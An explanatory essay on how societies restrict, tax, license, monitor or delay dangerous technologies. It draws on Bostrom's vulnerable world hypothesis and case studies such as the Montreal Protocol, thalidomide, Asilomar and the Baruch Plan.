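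The modern three-point seat belt spread much faster. Nils Bohlin, an engineer at Volvo, invented it in 1959. It halved the rate of injury in accidents and raised the odds of surviving a more serious crash by a third. Volvo patented the belt but let every other carmaker use the design for free. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh estimate that it has saved 250,000 to 350,000 lives in the United States alone. The open patent wasn't the only reason, since many of those people wore a belt because the law required it.

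From such cases they argue that everyone in the world has a moral claim to benefit materially from advanced technology. They base this partly on human rights, but accept that a rights claim no longer holds once people's basic needs are met. They also appeal to beneficence, the duty to do great good when it costs little. This duty has no upper limit, but advanced technologies are often very expensive to build. They reply that whether a cost is small depends on how much good it does, which is reasonable as ethics but won't persuade an investor who expects a return.

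Patents are one compromise. An inventor publishes the design in return for a temporary monopoly, which today lasts about 20 years. If the Chamberlens had patented their forceps on those terms, anybody could have copied them by the 1640s at the latest, some 80 years before Palfijn published.

The right policy depends on what is stopping the technology from spreading. If it is secret, publication solves the problem, and if it is too expensive, free licences or public funding can. These measures don't help much where people lack basic infrastructure, and Gabriel and Kasirzadeh note that two billion people still have no internet access.

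Volvo could safely open its seat belt patent because a seat belt protects the wearer and gives nobody a new way to hurt others. Opening the patent on a dangerous technology would spread the danger. Before opening a design, anyone should ask what a hostile user could do with it, and what would happen if a billion people used it at once. The second question would have been useful for leaded petrol, which did its harm through widespread ordinary use.

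### Limiting materials and banning uses

For a grey ball, a government can control the materials, license the users, make people pay for damage, tax the harm or release the technology in stages. Each of these works under different conditions.

Limits on materials work when a harmful use needs something scarce. Nuclear weapons are the standard example. Sandberg points out in *Differential Technology Development* that governments could not keep the general principles of the bomb secret, but could still restrict raw materials, processes and key components. He adds that political pressure has done more than law to maintain the system.

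Sandberg also reviews attempts to ban or restrict technologies. In his view, bans can work when the technology needs large, expensive and visible infrastructure, when few people want it, or when a single body decides and enforces. They tend to fail when people can develop the technology cheaply and out of sight, when the incentives to have it are strong, or when many parties are involved.

A 1995 international protocol banned blinding laser weapons before any army had used them in battle, and interest in them seems to have stayed low. Most countries banned human reproductive cloning, which few people wanted. But production and use of recreational drugs remain widespread after decades of efforts to stop them, and those efforts have drastically reduced scientific research on the drugs. In the 1990s the United States tried to limit the spread of strong encryption through export controls, but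 failed, largely because code crosses borders easily.

A government may do better by controlling something the activity depends on. A 2006 American law left online gambling legal but stopped banks and card companies from processing payments to gambling sites. Determined gamblers could get around this, but the law prevented a large American market from growing.

Sandberg chose these cases as illustrations, so they don't give a success rate. Several of the successes also involve things hardly anybody wanted, so they are weak evidence that a ban could hold back something people want badly.

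Bostrom calls restricting access to materials and equipment a great way to reduce some grey-ball threats, but thinks it fails when the ingredients are already widespread or too many industries need them. In his "easy nukes" scenario, for example, nobody could have collected all the glass and batteries.

These controls also suit grey balls better because some people will get around them. Sandberg found that none of the bans was completely effective. A control that stops 95 of every 100 ransomware attacks cuts the harm to about a twentieth. But stopping 95 of every 100 attempts to release a pathogen that can kill billions isn't enough, because a single release could cause the catastrophe. Controls on materials still matter for a suspected black ball, especially if a scarce ingredient is the only thing keeping it grey, but they have to be nearly perfect.

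### Licences, liability, taxes and staged release

Licensing works when there are few users and the authorities can identify them. In the United States, institutions that handle dangerous pathogens must assess the staff who will have access, and federal agencies also vet those staff. But Bostrom argues that someone whom one country rejects can look for another with looser rules, and that the controls focus on samples of microbes although the danger comes increasingly from information and techniques. Licensing also does little about harm that careful, qualified people cause through ordinary use of a product, as drivers did with leaded petrol.

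Liability, which makes whoever causes harm pay for it afterwards, works best for harms that are moderate, prompt and easy to trace. It encourages companies to look for dangers that regulators haven't thought of, but it works only if the victim can prove the cause and the defendant can pay. A child harmed by leaded petrol could not have traced a few lost IQ points to a particular refinery. Damage from a catastrophe would exceed what the defendant could pay. As Manheim argues about fragile systems, a company can lose no more than its own value, so a firm worth $10 billion has the same financial reason to avoid $10 billion of damage as $10 trillion. Compulsory insurance would raise this limit only as far as the insurers' own funds.

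A tax on harm, which economists call a Pigouvian tax, suits type 2b problems, in which many people each do a little damage. Suppose a product is worth $10 to its user and does $3 of damage to other people. With a $3 tax, the user still buys it and the public gets compensation. If the damage is $15, a $15 tax means the user won't buy it. The government doesn't have to decide who needs the product. Congestion charges for driving into a city work on the same principle.

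However, someone has to measure the damage, which is hard when most of it lies in the future. Nielsen raises this difficulty for a possible "AI danger tax", which he compares to a carbon tax. He also notes that some of the same AI models may benefit people who never pay for them, which would justify a subsidy, and that anonymous groups with almost no money could do substantial harm. Governments cannot collect taxes from such groups. Taxes also fail to deter people who want to cause the damage, since they would happily pay.

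Staged release means giving a technology to a small group first and expanding only if nothing goes wrong. It suits harms that appear quickly and are reversible. The group must also be large enough to reveal rare harms. If a product seriously harms one user in 10,000, a trial with 1,000 people has about a 10 per cent chance of producing a case. Raising that chance to 95 per cent would take about 30,000 people. The trial must also check for the right kind of harm. Leaded petrol would have passed a trial that counted only convulsions among motorists.

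Staging does not help when the first use could cause a disaster, as in Bostrom's type 0. He also warns that even where caution helps the first developer, it achieves little if less cautious developers then rush in.

### Putting protection ahead of danger

Seat belts, airbags and crumple zones made the car a paler grey without changing what it does. Bostrom's principle of differential technology development aims to reduce risk deliberately and in time, by slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. Sandberg describes the mechanism: "Leverage risk-reducing interactions between technologies by affecting their relative timing." He cites an ancient precedent, the Mohists, a Chinese school of the Warring States era who spread knowledge of defensive warfare and helped cities under siege, hoping to make aggression impractical.

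The case for working on timing rests partly on what Bostrom calls the technology completion conjecture, which holds that unless research effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that technology could give them. If this is even roughly true, a ban can only delay a dangerous technology, but the delay may be enough if protection against it arrives in the meantime.

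In the earlier example of a danger due in 20 years and an antidote due in 30, doubling the speed of all research halved the gap between them. Delaying only the danger by five years would also halve the gap, without bringing the danger closer. Bringing the antidote forward by five years as well would close the gap.

Sandberg thinks the methods for speeding up protection deserve more attention than they get. He describes three ways in which a technology can protect people:

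- A safety technology changes the dangerous technology itself. Permissive action links, for example, are locks that prevent anyone from using a nuclear weapon without a code.
- A defensive technology leaves the danger as it is and reduces the damage, as a seat belt does.
- A substitute gives people the same benefit with less risk. Solar power can replace coal, and other chemicals have replaced those that damaged the ozone layer.

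Safety technologies work badly if they come late. The American military resented the locks on its nuclear weapons and was slow to fit them, and Sandberg reports that the codes may have been deliberately set to all zeros.

Substitutes can benefit from early support. The price of a solar module has fallen by about 20 per cent each time the total number shipped has doubled, so ten doublings reduce it to about 11 per cent of its starting level. Buyers of expensive early panels therefore made panels cheaper for later buyers. Sandberg thinks this is a better model than the Manhattan Project or the Apollo moon landings, which probably saved a decade or more but took a noticeable share of a superpower's budget.

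He also imagines a history in which people had vaccines before they began long sea voyages, and thinks this would have prevented the great epidemics in the Americas. Ocean-going ships might then have been a different colour for the peoples they reached, but only if the Europeans had been willing to share the vaccines.

The unilateralist's curse, in which the most optimistic person in a group decides for everyone, helps protective projects because a good project needs only one funder. If ten funders consider it independently and each has a 70 per cent chance of wrongly rejecting it, there is still a 97 per cent chance that at least one will fund it. New funding also meets less political resistance than a ban, and Sandberg remarks that academic research follows money readily, perhaps too much so.

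Protective work still needs funding, and Nielsen argues that the market undersupplies safety because much of the benefit goes to people who didn't pay for it. Funding will not always be enough, however. Bostrom says the strategy cannot by itself solve a vulnerability that persists because protection is much harder to develop than destruction.

### Buterin's d/acc

Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the blockchain platform Ethereum, proposed a related idea called d/acc in his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*. In a follow-up, *d/acc* (2025), he spells the name out as "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration". He wants to speed up technology in general, but to favour technologies that help people defend themselves over those that help them do harm. He also favours technologies that spread power over those that concentrate it in an elite, which "decides what is true, false,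 good or evil on behalf of everyone". He worries most about superintelligent AI, which he fears could cause either doom or a permanent loss of human power.

Bostrom's principle is only a preference for protection. Buterin's addition matters because a technology can protect people while giving someone control over them. A worldwide network of cameras that stopped every bomber would satisfy Bostrom's principle but fail Buterin's test unless control of the network were widely shared.

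The two parts of d/acc can also conflict. A cheap benchtop machine that lets anybody make DNA spreads power, but it could help create a type 1 vulnerability, in which a few people can cause mass destruction. Bostrom would rather have a few closely monitored companies do the work, which concentrates power. Spreading power seems sensible for an ordinary grey ball, because people can correct mistakes and an overbearing authority is a real danger. It is much harder to defend when one user in a million could do irreparable harm.

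Nielsen sees considerable overlap between the two approaches and thinks neither solves the problem of making protective work profitable enough that it doesn't depend on altruism. Buterin is among those developing new financial tools for this. Nielsen is also uneasy that answering every technological danger with more technology shifts power towards those who can build it. Sharing the finished technology widely would only partly address that worry, because the builders would still decide what to build.

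### Telling protective work from dangerous work

To favour protective technologies, people have to recognise them early. Funding committees might fail to do this, since even inventors and military censors have misjudged what a technology would do. When asked whether the machine gun would make war more terrible, its inventor, Hiram Maxim, replied, "No, it will make war impossible." In the 1960s, Soviet officials told the physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev that his work on surfaces that do not reflect radar had no significant military or economic value, and the military censors let him publish it. American engineers translated his book and used it in the stealth bomber project.

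Sandberg replies that a judgement that is often unreliable can still be sound in easier cases. He thinks people can better anticipate a technology's effects when the risk follows from a defining feature. For example, physicists knew from the energy of nuclear reactions that a nuclear bomb would be far more powerful than a chemical one. He thinks prediction is also easier when a technology improves in small steps, because people can extend what they learned from earlier versions, or when it spreads slowly enough for them to observe its effects, as cars did.

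Protective technologies are easier to judge when they act directly on the danger. For example, quantum computers are expected to break nearly all the encryption in use now, and new encryption that they could not break removes that weakness. Similarly, better screening of DNA orders stops a company from unknowingly making part of a pathogen for a customer.

Some protective work carries dangers of its own. Biologists have proposed giving engineered organisms a different genetic code from the natural one, so that they could not exchange genes with wild species. Sandberg lists this as a way to contain them, but warns that researchers would have to make sure such organisms did not gain an advantage over natural ones. The submarine-tracking sensor described earlier would also look protective, but could make a nuclear first strike safer for the attacker.

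It helps to ask how the technology reduces a named risk, and then what an attacker could do with it. Sandberg says people often disagree about whether a technology is good but disagree less about what would make it safer. When experts can't say whether a research programme is protective on balance, funders may be able to support the safer parts separately. Defenders of research that makes pathogens more transmissible say it helps to prepare for pandemics. Sandberg would instead put the effort into vaccines against the whole class of pathogens.

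### Four routes for a black ball

If a black ball is coming and no adequate protection is likely, Bostrom sees four ways to prevent devastation. People could restrict the technology, change what people want, build extremely effective preventive policing, or build effective global governance. The table matches these options to his types of vulnerability. Bostrom says least about type 0, so the last column follows partly from his definition of it.

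| Route | Type 1: a few people can cause mass destruction | Type 2a: powerful actors gain from destruction | Type 2b: many small harms add up | Type 0: a hidden risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Restrict the technology | Buys time if ingredients or research are easy to control | Works if every rival stops | Works best with a good substitute | Works only if somebody suspects the risk |
| Change motives | Very little effect | Could help greatly, because the actors are few | Helps in a narrow range of cases | No direct effect, since nobody intends harm |
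| Preventive policing | Essential | Little effect, and could make matters worse | Sometimes needed | Could enforce a halt once people know the risk |
| Global governance | Needed if some states won't police their own people | Essential | Needed to make every state take part | Could stop others from rushing in |

Restriction works best when it targets a particular line of research, for the reasons Sandberg gives about bans. Bostrom rejects a general halt to invention as unrealistic and ruinous.

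Changing motives could make a large difference in type 2a. Bostrom remarks that "safe first strike", in which the superpower that attacks first survives, would be far less alarming if the two sides felt about each other as Finland and Sweden do. Changing the motives of a handful of governments is difficult, but easier than changing those of every potential mass murderer.

For type 1, changing people's motives would reduce the risk only slightly. The apocalyptic residual is the few people who would destroy civilisation whatever the consequences for themselves. Halving it would shrink it by only about 0.3 orders of magnitude (log₁₀ 2), while the number of such people needed for devastation is uncertain by several orders. Bostrom's estimate that this would cut the risk by 5 or 10 per cent follows from the width of that range. If the range spans three orders of magnitude, the risk falls by 0.3/3,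 or 10 per cent, and if it spans six, by 0.3/6, or 5 per cent. Removing nine-tenths of the residual, a whole order of magnitude, would cut the risk by only 17 to 33 per cent.

This calculation assumes that everyone in the residual can use the technology. In the first few years, perhaps only specialists in a certain kind of laboratory can, and Bostrom thinks screening applicants for jobs there could then reduce the risk noticeably. That might give governments time to prepare before the technique becomes easy.

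Policing suits type 1 because it can stop people whom neither persuasion nor punishment would deter, but it has to be extremely reliable. Suppose each of the 8,000 people in the earlier estimate of the residual makes one attempt. Policing that stops 99.9 per cent of attempts would let eight through. Civilisation would survive the destruction of eight cities, but probably not the release of even one pathogen that kills billions. To have a 90 per cent chance of stopping all 8,000 attempts, the police could miss no more than about one in 76,000.

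Pollution usually doesn't need such policing, because it builds up slowly, governments can punish polluters afterwards, and it doesn't matter if a few go unpunished. Bostrom does imagine type 2b cases that would need it, such as an invention that made organised crime much easier to expand. For type 2a, better control at home could even do harm. He notes that the bloodiest wars between states have depended on governments that were very good at collecting taxes, conscripting soldiers and spreading propaganda.

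In type 2a, only an authority above the rival states could reliably solve the problem. In "safe first strike", this authority would order every state to dismantle its nuclear weapons, and would inspect each state as intrusively as necessary. It might keep some weapons itself, in case a state secretly rebuilt its own. For the worst type 1 cases, Bostrom thinks the world would need both routes, because a single country that refused to watch its citizens would endanger everyone. He accepts that a country might refuse for admirable reasons, such as a constitutional right to privacy.

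### The High-tech Panopticon

Bostrom describes the "High-tech Panopticon" to show what extreme preventive policing might look like. Everybody wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and sound, and AI classifies what the wearer is doing. If something looks suspicious, the recording goes to a "patriot monitoring station", where a "freedom officer" watches it. The officer can speak to the wearer, ask for a better view or send an inspector, the police or a drone. The system blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces until an investigation needs them. People may take the tag off only where there are enough other sensors. Bostrom says he chose the Orwellian names to remind readers how a government could misuse such a system.

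Bostrom calculates that monitoring everyone at $140 per person per year would cost less than 1 per cent of world GDP. With about 8.3 billion people and a world GDP of roughly $120 trillion at market exchange rates, the cost today would be about $1.16 trillion a year, or 0.97 per cent. It would pass 1 per cent if the price rose above about $145 per person. In 2019, when there were 7.7 billion people and GDP was about $88 trillion, the share would have been about 1.2 per cent, so Bostrom may have used the higher GDP figure that adjusts for local prices.

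The share would be much larger in poor countries. Where GDP per head is $1,000, a tag would cost 14 per cent of it, so richer countries would have to pay if they wanted everybody covered.

Nobody has shown that $140 a year, or 38 cents a day, is achievable. The cost may depend more on false alarms than on the cameras. Suppose an officer needs five minutes to review each false alarm and works 1,800 hours a year. The world would need about 384,000 officers if the AI wrongly flagged each person once a year, and 140 million if it did so once a day. At $10,000 an officer, wages for the 140 million would be $1.4 trillion, more than the budget for the whole system.

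Bostrom suggests that the system could pay for itself by nearly eliminating many kinds of crime, which would reduce the cost of police, courts and prisons. That is possible, but only if the system works as claimed and its operators do not commit crimes of their own. He also mentions a smaller version, in which only people on a list of "individuals of heightened concern" would wear tags. This would be much cheaper, but it would miss anyone the authorities had no reason to suspect.

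### Tyranny and radicalisation

The obvious objection is that a government with such a system could keep itself in power for ever. Bostrom accepts that it could help despots put down rebellions and let an intolerant majority persecute people with unpopular beliefs. People who knew that everything was recorded might also become blander and more guarded. A world government would add the risk of a single point of failure, because nobody outside it could show that another way of governing was better. He quotes Sanchez's (2013) warning that an architecture of surveillance, even one used scrupulously for years, would be hard to dismantle and too powerful a tool in the wrong hands.

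Bostrom replies that designers could require several independent bodies to approve any use of the system, and could show each official only the information needed for the task. He adds that a system designed carefully in a calm period might keep frightened governments from building a worse one in a crisis. He also argues that some added risk of tyranny could be worth accepting if the system prevented something equally bad.

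The last reply is correct. If surveillance cut the chance of devastation from 10 to 2 per cent, it would be worth having on these grounds as long as it raised the chance of an equally bad tyranny by less than 8 percentage points. But nobody can estimate either change well. The first reply depends on the separate bodies staying independent of the government they are meant to restrain, and Bostrom says that how likely this is in practice is a separate question. He gives no overall verdict on whether the world should have such a system, and claims only that the danger of a black ball is one substantial reason in its favour.

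Ćirković worries that surveillance could produce the people it is meant to catch. He calls this the "Ye Wenjie effect", after a character in Cixin Liu's novel *The Three-Body Problem*. During China's Cultural Revolution, Ye sees Red Guards beat her father to death, and the authorities send her to a labour brigade. She comes to despise humanity, and when she later receives a message from an alien civilisation, she invites it to invade. Ćirković proposes that totalitarianism radicalises a significant part of the apocalyptic residual. More surveillance could then lead to more oppression and so create more people who want destruction, which would seem to justify more surveillance. He recommends research on deradicalisation and policies that limit totalitarian movements.

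A novel can illustrate how this might happen but not how often it does. Ćirković also cites scholars on the morbid ideology of totalitarian regimes, but he gives no figures for how many people such regimes radicalise. Bostrom's arithmetic also limits the objection, because doubling the residual would raise type 1 risk by only about as much as halving it would cut it, and very effective policing could outweigh that increase. By the same arithmetic, deradicalisation would not achieve much either, though Ćirković would settle for buying a little time.

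His argument is stronger for type 2a. If surveillance helps brutal governments survive, some of the powerful actors who could cause a catastrophe will be worse people, and domestic policing will not stop them.

### Who would be in charge

In *Existential security*, Hobson and Corry (2023) respond to a proposal by Nathan Sears, a scholar of international relations, to extend the idea of national security to the survival of the species. They ask who would get to speak for humanity, and fear rule by a "global security elite" that would work within the existing hierarchy of states and present its own interests as everyone's. They also distinguish a threat, which is direct and looming, from a risk, which may be distant and uncertain. A government can end emergency measures when a threat has passed, but some risk always remains, so measures against risk could spread without limit.

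Their evidence is mostly historical and conceptual. They point to a record of violence in the name of humanity and civilisation, but don't examine how an actual body for controlling dangerous technologies has behaved. Ćirković thinks they have misunderstood Bostrom, whose measures would be proportionate to the danger. Bostrom does limit his argument to acts that a very large majority strongly opposes, and to international problems where failure would mean devastation, so it doesn't support surveillance to enforce ordinary laws.

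Hobson and Corry are nevertheless right about who might hold the power. Bostrom says that, for the vulnerable world hypothesis, it would in theory be enough for one superpower to become so dominant that it could impose a solution on everybody else in an emergency. He adds that the power to prevent devastation need not rely on "fully legitimate means". He isn't recommending this, but it means that a system could solve the problem he describes and still be exactly what Hobson and Corry fear. Keeping the response proportionate to the danger also gives little protection if the people who run the system estimate the danger themselves.

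Nielsen is extremely hesitant about the Panopticon and suspects there are other solutions, but he thinks it is worth asking whether people could design "provably beneficial surveillance". This would detect and suppress catastrophic risks while guaranteeing liberties at least as good as today's. He uses "provable" to mean very strong guarantees, with mathematical proofs where possible and practical safeguards elsewhere.

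Nielsen is somewhat encouraged that serious abuses by companies like Apple seem to be rare, even though Apple, he says, knows far more about him than the Stasi, the East German secret police, knew about the average citizen. This is an impression, and Apple is subject to courts and competitors that a world surveillance authority might not face. Nielsen also argues that surveillance could be much improved, because most of it so far has had little outside oversight, has rarely divided the work among people with different motives, and has often faced no effective competition. But he also says that surveillance is naturally a monopoly, which makes competition the hardest of these safeguards to add.

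He leaves the design to future work. Laboratories that handle the most dangerous pathogens would be a sensible place to try one, because staff there already accept vetting and a small group could do great harm. Outside inspectors could check whether the monitors had missed planted violations or used the recordings for any other purpose.

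## Turning a harm into an opening for better rules

Most responses to grey and black balls need a law, a treaty or a budget, and governments often refuse these until something has gone wrong. A harm can therefore make reform possible if people survive it and somebody has a good proposal ready, but this doesn't justify letting a preventable harm happen.

### Policy windows and focusing events

In 1984 the political scientist John Kingdon described policy-making as three streams of activity. In the problem stream, issues compete for officials' attention. In the policy stream, specialists work out solutions. The politics stream consists of the national mood, interest groups' demands and the balance of parties in government. When the three come together, they open a policy window, a short period in which advocates can get a proposal adopted. A disaster directly supplies only the problem, and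 the window may close before anyone has written a workable rule.

Kingdon called a crisis that draws attention to a problem a focusing event. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) explains how one of its co-authors, the disaster policy scholar Thomas Birkland, later tightened the definition. The event must be sudden and fairly rare, it must harm a particular place or group or reveal a possible harm to one, and the public and officials must learn of it at almost the same time. Birkland speaks of "potential" focusing events because nobody can know beforehand how much attention one will attract.

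Leaded petrol never produced such a moment, because it did its damage slowly and everywhere. DeLeo and colleagues argue that COVID-19 did not fit the definition either, since experts had expected a pandemic and this one took months to spread across the world. Officials usually learn of such problems through indicators, meaning statistics that gradually get worse. If the numbers rise fast enough, as they did for Ebola in 2014, they can have an effect similar to a sudden shock.

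Birkland (1998), in *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, studied natural disasters and industrial accidents and found that most focusing events change which issues dominate the agenda in their field. New laws are harder to get. DeLeo and colleagues report that many disasters fail to mobilise people strongly, and that a window for policy change tends not to open after a single event but usually requires accumulated experience of similar ones. These findings don't give a percentage for how often disasters change policy, and any such figure would depend on which disasters the researchers counted and how long they waited for a law.

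Some events break a political deadlock, as the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989 did when it led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990 after years of disagreement in Congress. School shootings in the United States, by contrast, get a great deal of attention but seldom change the law, because each side fills the debate with its own account of the problem. A new law does not prove that anyone has learned from the disaster, since many laws passed after disasters only give more money to existing programmes.

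### The ozone layer from 1974 to 1987

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) damage the ozone layer, which absorbs ultraviolet radiation that causes skin cancer, but for decades they looked like a white ball. General Motors discovered them in the 1920s. CFCs replaced refrigerants that were poisonous, such as ammonia, or highly flammable, such as propane. Manufacturers later used CFCs in spray cans and insulating foam, and to clean electronics.

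In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs drift up to the stratosphere and release chlorine there. The chlorine acts as a catalyst, so one atom can destroy many ozone molecules. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) describes how DuPont, the largest producer, responded by helping to pay for research, asking for a delay of two or three years, and warning that the industries concerned employed 200,000 Americans. DuPont also promised to stop production if "credible research" showed a significant threat.

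Consumers acted before governments did. In 1975 Johnson Wax announced that it would stop using CFCs in its sprays, other companies followed, and federal agencies then proposed to phase out non-essential aerosols. But the public lost interest once the spray cans had gone. By 1983 the National Academy of Sciences had cut its estimate of eventual ozone loss to between 2 and 4 per cent, and the Reagan administration had little interest in new rules. DuPont, which according to Dialogue Earth had identified a leading substitute in 1976, stopped funding its research on alternatives because customers would not pay more for them. The first opportunity for wider rules had passed, and most uses of CFCs were unaffected.

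In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, which nobody had predicted. Scientists still disagreed about whether chlorine or a natural process had caused it, so Maxwell and Briscoe call it a political trigger, even if not a scientific one. A "hole" alarmed the public in a way that a declining trend had not.

DuPont's interests had also changed. CFCs had become a cheap commodity with thin profits, while the substitutes would sell for five to ten times as much and few competitors could make them. Only regulation could create a market for these substitutes. The company also expected strict American rules, and American producers had already lost about 20 per cent of the world market because of the earlier action on aerosols, while European firms carried on. In September 1986 DuPont came out in support of an international limit, which would bind its competitors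 too. Maxwell and Briscoe call such alliances coalitions of "the green and the greedy".

### How the Montreal Protocol made joining worthwhile

ADST, an association that records the memories of American diplomats, interviewed Robert Reinstein, who negotiated the main control and trade articles for the United States. The talks first deadlocked because the Americans wanted to limit each country's consumption, meaning production plus imports minus exports, while the Europeans wanted to limit production. The Europeans exported about 40 per cent of what they produced, so under a production limit they could have met their own needs by exporting less, which would have left importing countries short. Reinstein and a European counterpart worked out over dinner that the treaty could limit both. Neither had authority to propose this, so they asked a Swedish delegate to do it.

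The treaty, signed in September 1987, banned trade in the controlled chemicals with countries that stayed out. It also provided for later restrictions on products containing them, such as refrigerators, and for a study of products made with them. Without these rules, a country outside the treaty could have kept using cheap CFCs and undercut everyone else. Reinstein says everybody eventually joined and the parties never had to impose the restrictions. Developing countries got a ten-year grace period, which would end early if their use per person passed a set level.

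The treaty at first required only a 50 per cent cut, spread over about a decade. In March 1988 DuPont announced that it would phase out CFCs, and it says it spent $500 million on substitutes over the next few years, according to MIT Technology Review. In 1990 governments raised the cut to 100 per cent. Industry experts sat behind the negotiators and answered technical questions, and from 1988 a joint panel of government and industry experts advised on what could be phased out and when. The early target made the next one cheaper to meet, so it did not have to be sufficient on its own.

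### How well the ozone layer is recovering

The Ozone Secretariat, which serves the treaty, reported in November 2026 that countries had phased out 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* puts the ozone layer's expected return to 1980 levels at about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. Those dates come from a 2022 assessment, and the full 2026 assessment, due at the end of the year, may revise them.

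The ozone hole varies a lot from year to year. WMO (2026), the UN's weather agency, found that the 2025 hole was the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992, with peak ozone loss more than a quarter below the 1990–2010 average. The 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years by average area. NOAA (2026), the US ocean and atmosphere agency, attributes its size to an unusually strong polar vortex and estimates that it would have been up to 3.5 million square kilometres larger if ozone-depleting chemicals had been at their 2000 levels. NOAA still expects the ozone layer to recover later this century.

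The treaty has gaps. It exempts ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use as raw materials, because negotiators thought only 0.5 per cent would escape and that use would decline. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) describes a study that puts the leakage at about 3.6 per cent and finds that this use grew by 163 per cent between 2000 and 2024. The study estimates a delay of 6 to 11 years in the recovery over the middle latitudes. (The article's new date of 2073 doesn't fit WMO's date of 2040 for the world outside the poles, so the length of the delay is safer to quote than the date.)

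Some substitutes turned out to be grey balls. Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) spare the ozone layer but are strong greenhouse gases, and in 2016 the parties agreed to cut them too. Detecting such surprises takes instruments. Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026) reports the WMO's warning that the ability to track the ozone layer's recovery is disappearing. At their November meeting, the parties agreed on a $695 million fund for developing countries for 2027 to 2029, but could not agree on how to run new monitoring stations.

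Better monitoring might also have brought the original warning sooner. *The emergence of human influence on the ozone layer by the 1960s*, a 2026 paper, concludes that instruments as good as today's satellites could have detected human damage in the late 1950s, about 30 years before scientists discovered the ozone hole. The main cause at that time was carbon tetrachloride, a solvent.

### Thalidomide, a harm that had occurred

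A West German company began selling thalidomide as a sedative in 1957, and doctors in many countries gave it to pregnant women for morning sickness. The drug caused severe defects, often of the limbs, in roughly 10,000 babies. Most Americans avoided this harm because Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration, repeatedly refused to approve the drug without better evidence of safety.

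Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating the drug industry since 1959, mainly because of its prices. By the summer of 1962 he had a bill, but other senators had badly weakened it. In July the *Washington Post* reported Kelsey's story, and by October Congress had unanimously passed a stronger law. Manufacturers now had to prove that a new drug worked, and the agency had to approve it before anyone could sell it. Under the old law, a drug could go on sale if the agency did not object in time.

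Thalidomide worked as a sedative, so the new test of effectiveness would not have stopped it. Congress adopted that test because it was already in Kefauver's bill. His proposals to lower prices did not make it into the law. The disaster gave the bill enough votes to pass, but the law's contents came largely from work done before the public had heard of the drug.

### Asilomar, a harm only feared

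Biologists paused some recombinant DNA experiments in 1974, although nobody had been hurt. About 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California the following February and agreed to match the precautions to the risk. Riskier experiments would need more secure laboratories and weakened microbes that could not survive outside them, and a few experiments would not go ahead. The US National Institutes of Health turned the agreement into guidelines in 1976 and relaxed them over the following years as the feared accidents did not happen.

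The pause delayed the researchers' work by some months, but in return they could continue it under rules they had largely written themselves. Many of them also depended on the same public funder, which could enforce the guidelines by withholding money. The organisers kept biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes off the agenda, which made agreement easier and left those problems to others.

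Forty years later, the law professor Henry Greely took part in a similar meeting, which he describes in *Governing emerging technologies* (Greely, 2022). In January 2015, 14 academics met in Napa, California, to discuss CRISPR, a method that had made editing DNA much cheaper and easier. They supported research on human cells but opposed editing embryos to make babies until it was safe and society approved. National academies later took broadly the same position. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of two girls from embryos he had edited.

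The meeting did not stop He, who falsely claimed to have met the academies' conditions. Greely argues that nearly four years of discussion helped produce almost unanimous condemnation. A Chinese court later sent He to prison for three years. Norms agreed in advance can restrain scientists who care what their colleagues think and prepare everyone else to respond, but one determined person can still ignore them.

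### The Baruch Plan, a harm that changed too little

Even harm on the scale of Hiroshima and Nagasaki was not enough to produce reform. In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the United Nations under which an international authority would control every dangerous stage of atomic energy, from uranium mining onwards. The authority would inspect all countries, and no country could veto the punishment of violators. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working.

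The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and inspections afterwards. It had no bomb of its own, and the American plan would have ended its attempt to build one while the Americans kept theirs for an unspecified time. It also expected to be outvoted in any body without a veto. The Americans would not disarm in return for only a promise. Bostrom notes that many of the scientists who had built the bomb favoured international control, but they had little influence because others now made nuclear policy. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949. Spies had helped, but Bostrom thinks it would have succeeded within another year or two without them.

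### What differed

| | Ozone, 1987 | Thalidomide, 1962 | Asilomar, 1975 | Baruch Plan, 1946 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harm | Visible, cause still disputed | Thousands of disabled children | Only feared | Two cities destroyed |
| Proposal | A framework treaty from 1985 | A bill before Congress | Graded precautions | A detailed plan |
| Alternative | Substitute chemicals | Other sedatives | Weakened microbes | None that rivals trusted |
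| Who had to agree | The main producing countries | One legislature | Researchers and their funders | Two rival powers |
| What they gained | New markets, shared limits | Public approval | Permission to continue | Too little for either side |
| Result | Treaty, later tightened | Law | Guidelines, later relaxed | No agreement |

The amount of harm does little to explain which events led to rules. The worst event produced no agreement, while rules followed within two years of the one that had no victims. A ready proposal was not enough either, since all four cases had one. In the three successes, the people who had to agree could accept the rules without giving up something they thought vital. In the failed case, the United States and the Soviet Union each believed that the other's order of steps would leave them exposed, and this problem, unlike dependence on a harmful chemical, could not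 be solved with a substitute.

We can't separate these causes with four chosen cases. Rivalry between the powers might have defeated the Baruch Plan whatever its terms. But rivals can agree when they are giving up something replaceable. The Soviet Union joined the Montreal Protocol during the Cold War, after the negotiators had taken account of its concern about fire extinguishers in military aircraft.

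### Preparing for the next window

Someone who expects a grey ball to cause trouble can prepare in five steps. Suppose, for example, that some DNA synthesis companies screen orders for dangerous sequences, others don't, and no law requires screening.

1. *Have a proposal ready.* Governments signed the Vienna Convention, the framework for the Montreal Protocol, two months before the ozone hole became public. For DNA synthesis, the advocates would draft a screening law now, with definitions, penalties and a budget.
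2. *Agree in advance what evidence triggers action.* DuPont's promise to respond to "credible research" named no measurement and no judge, so the company could go on asking for more research. A better trigger might be that inspectors place 100 disguised test orders a year, and that screening becomes compulsory if companies fill more than five of them.
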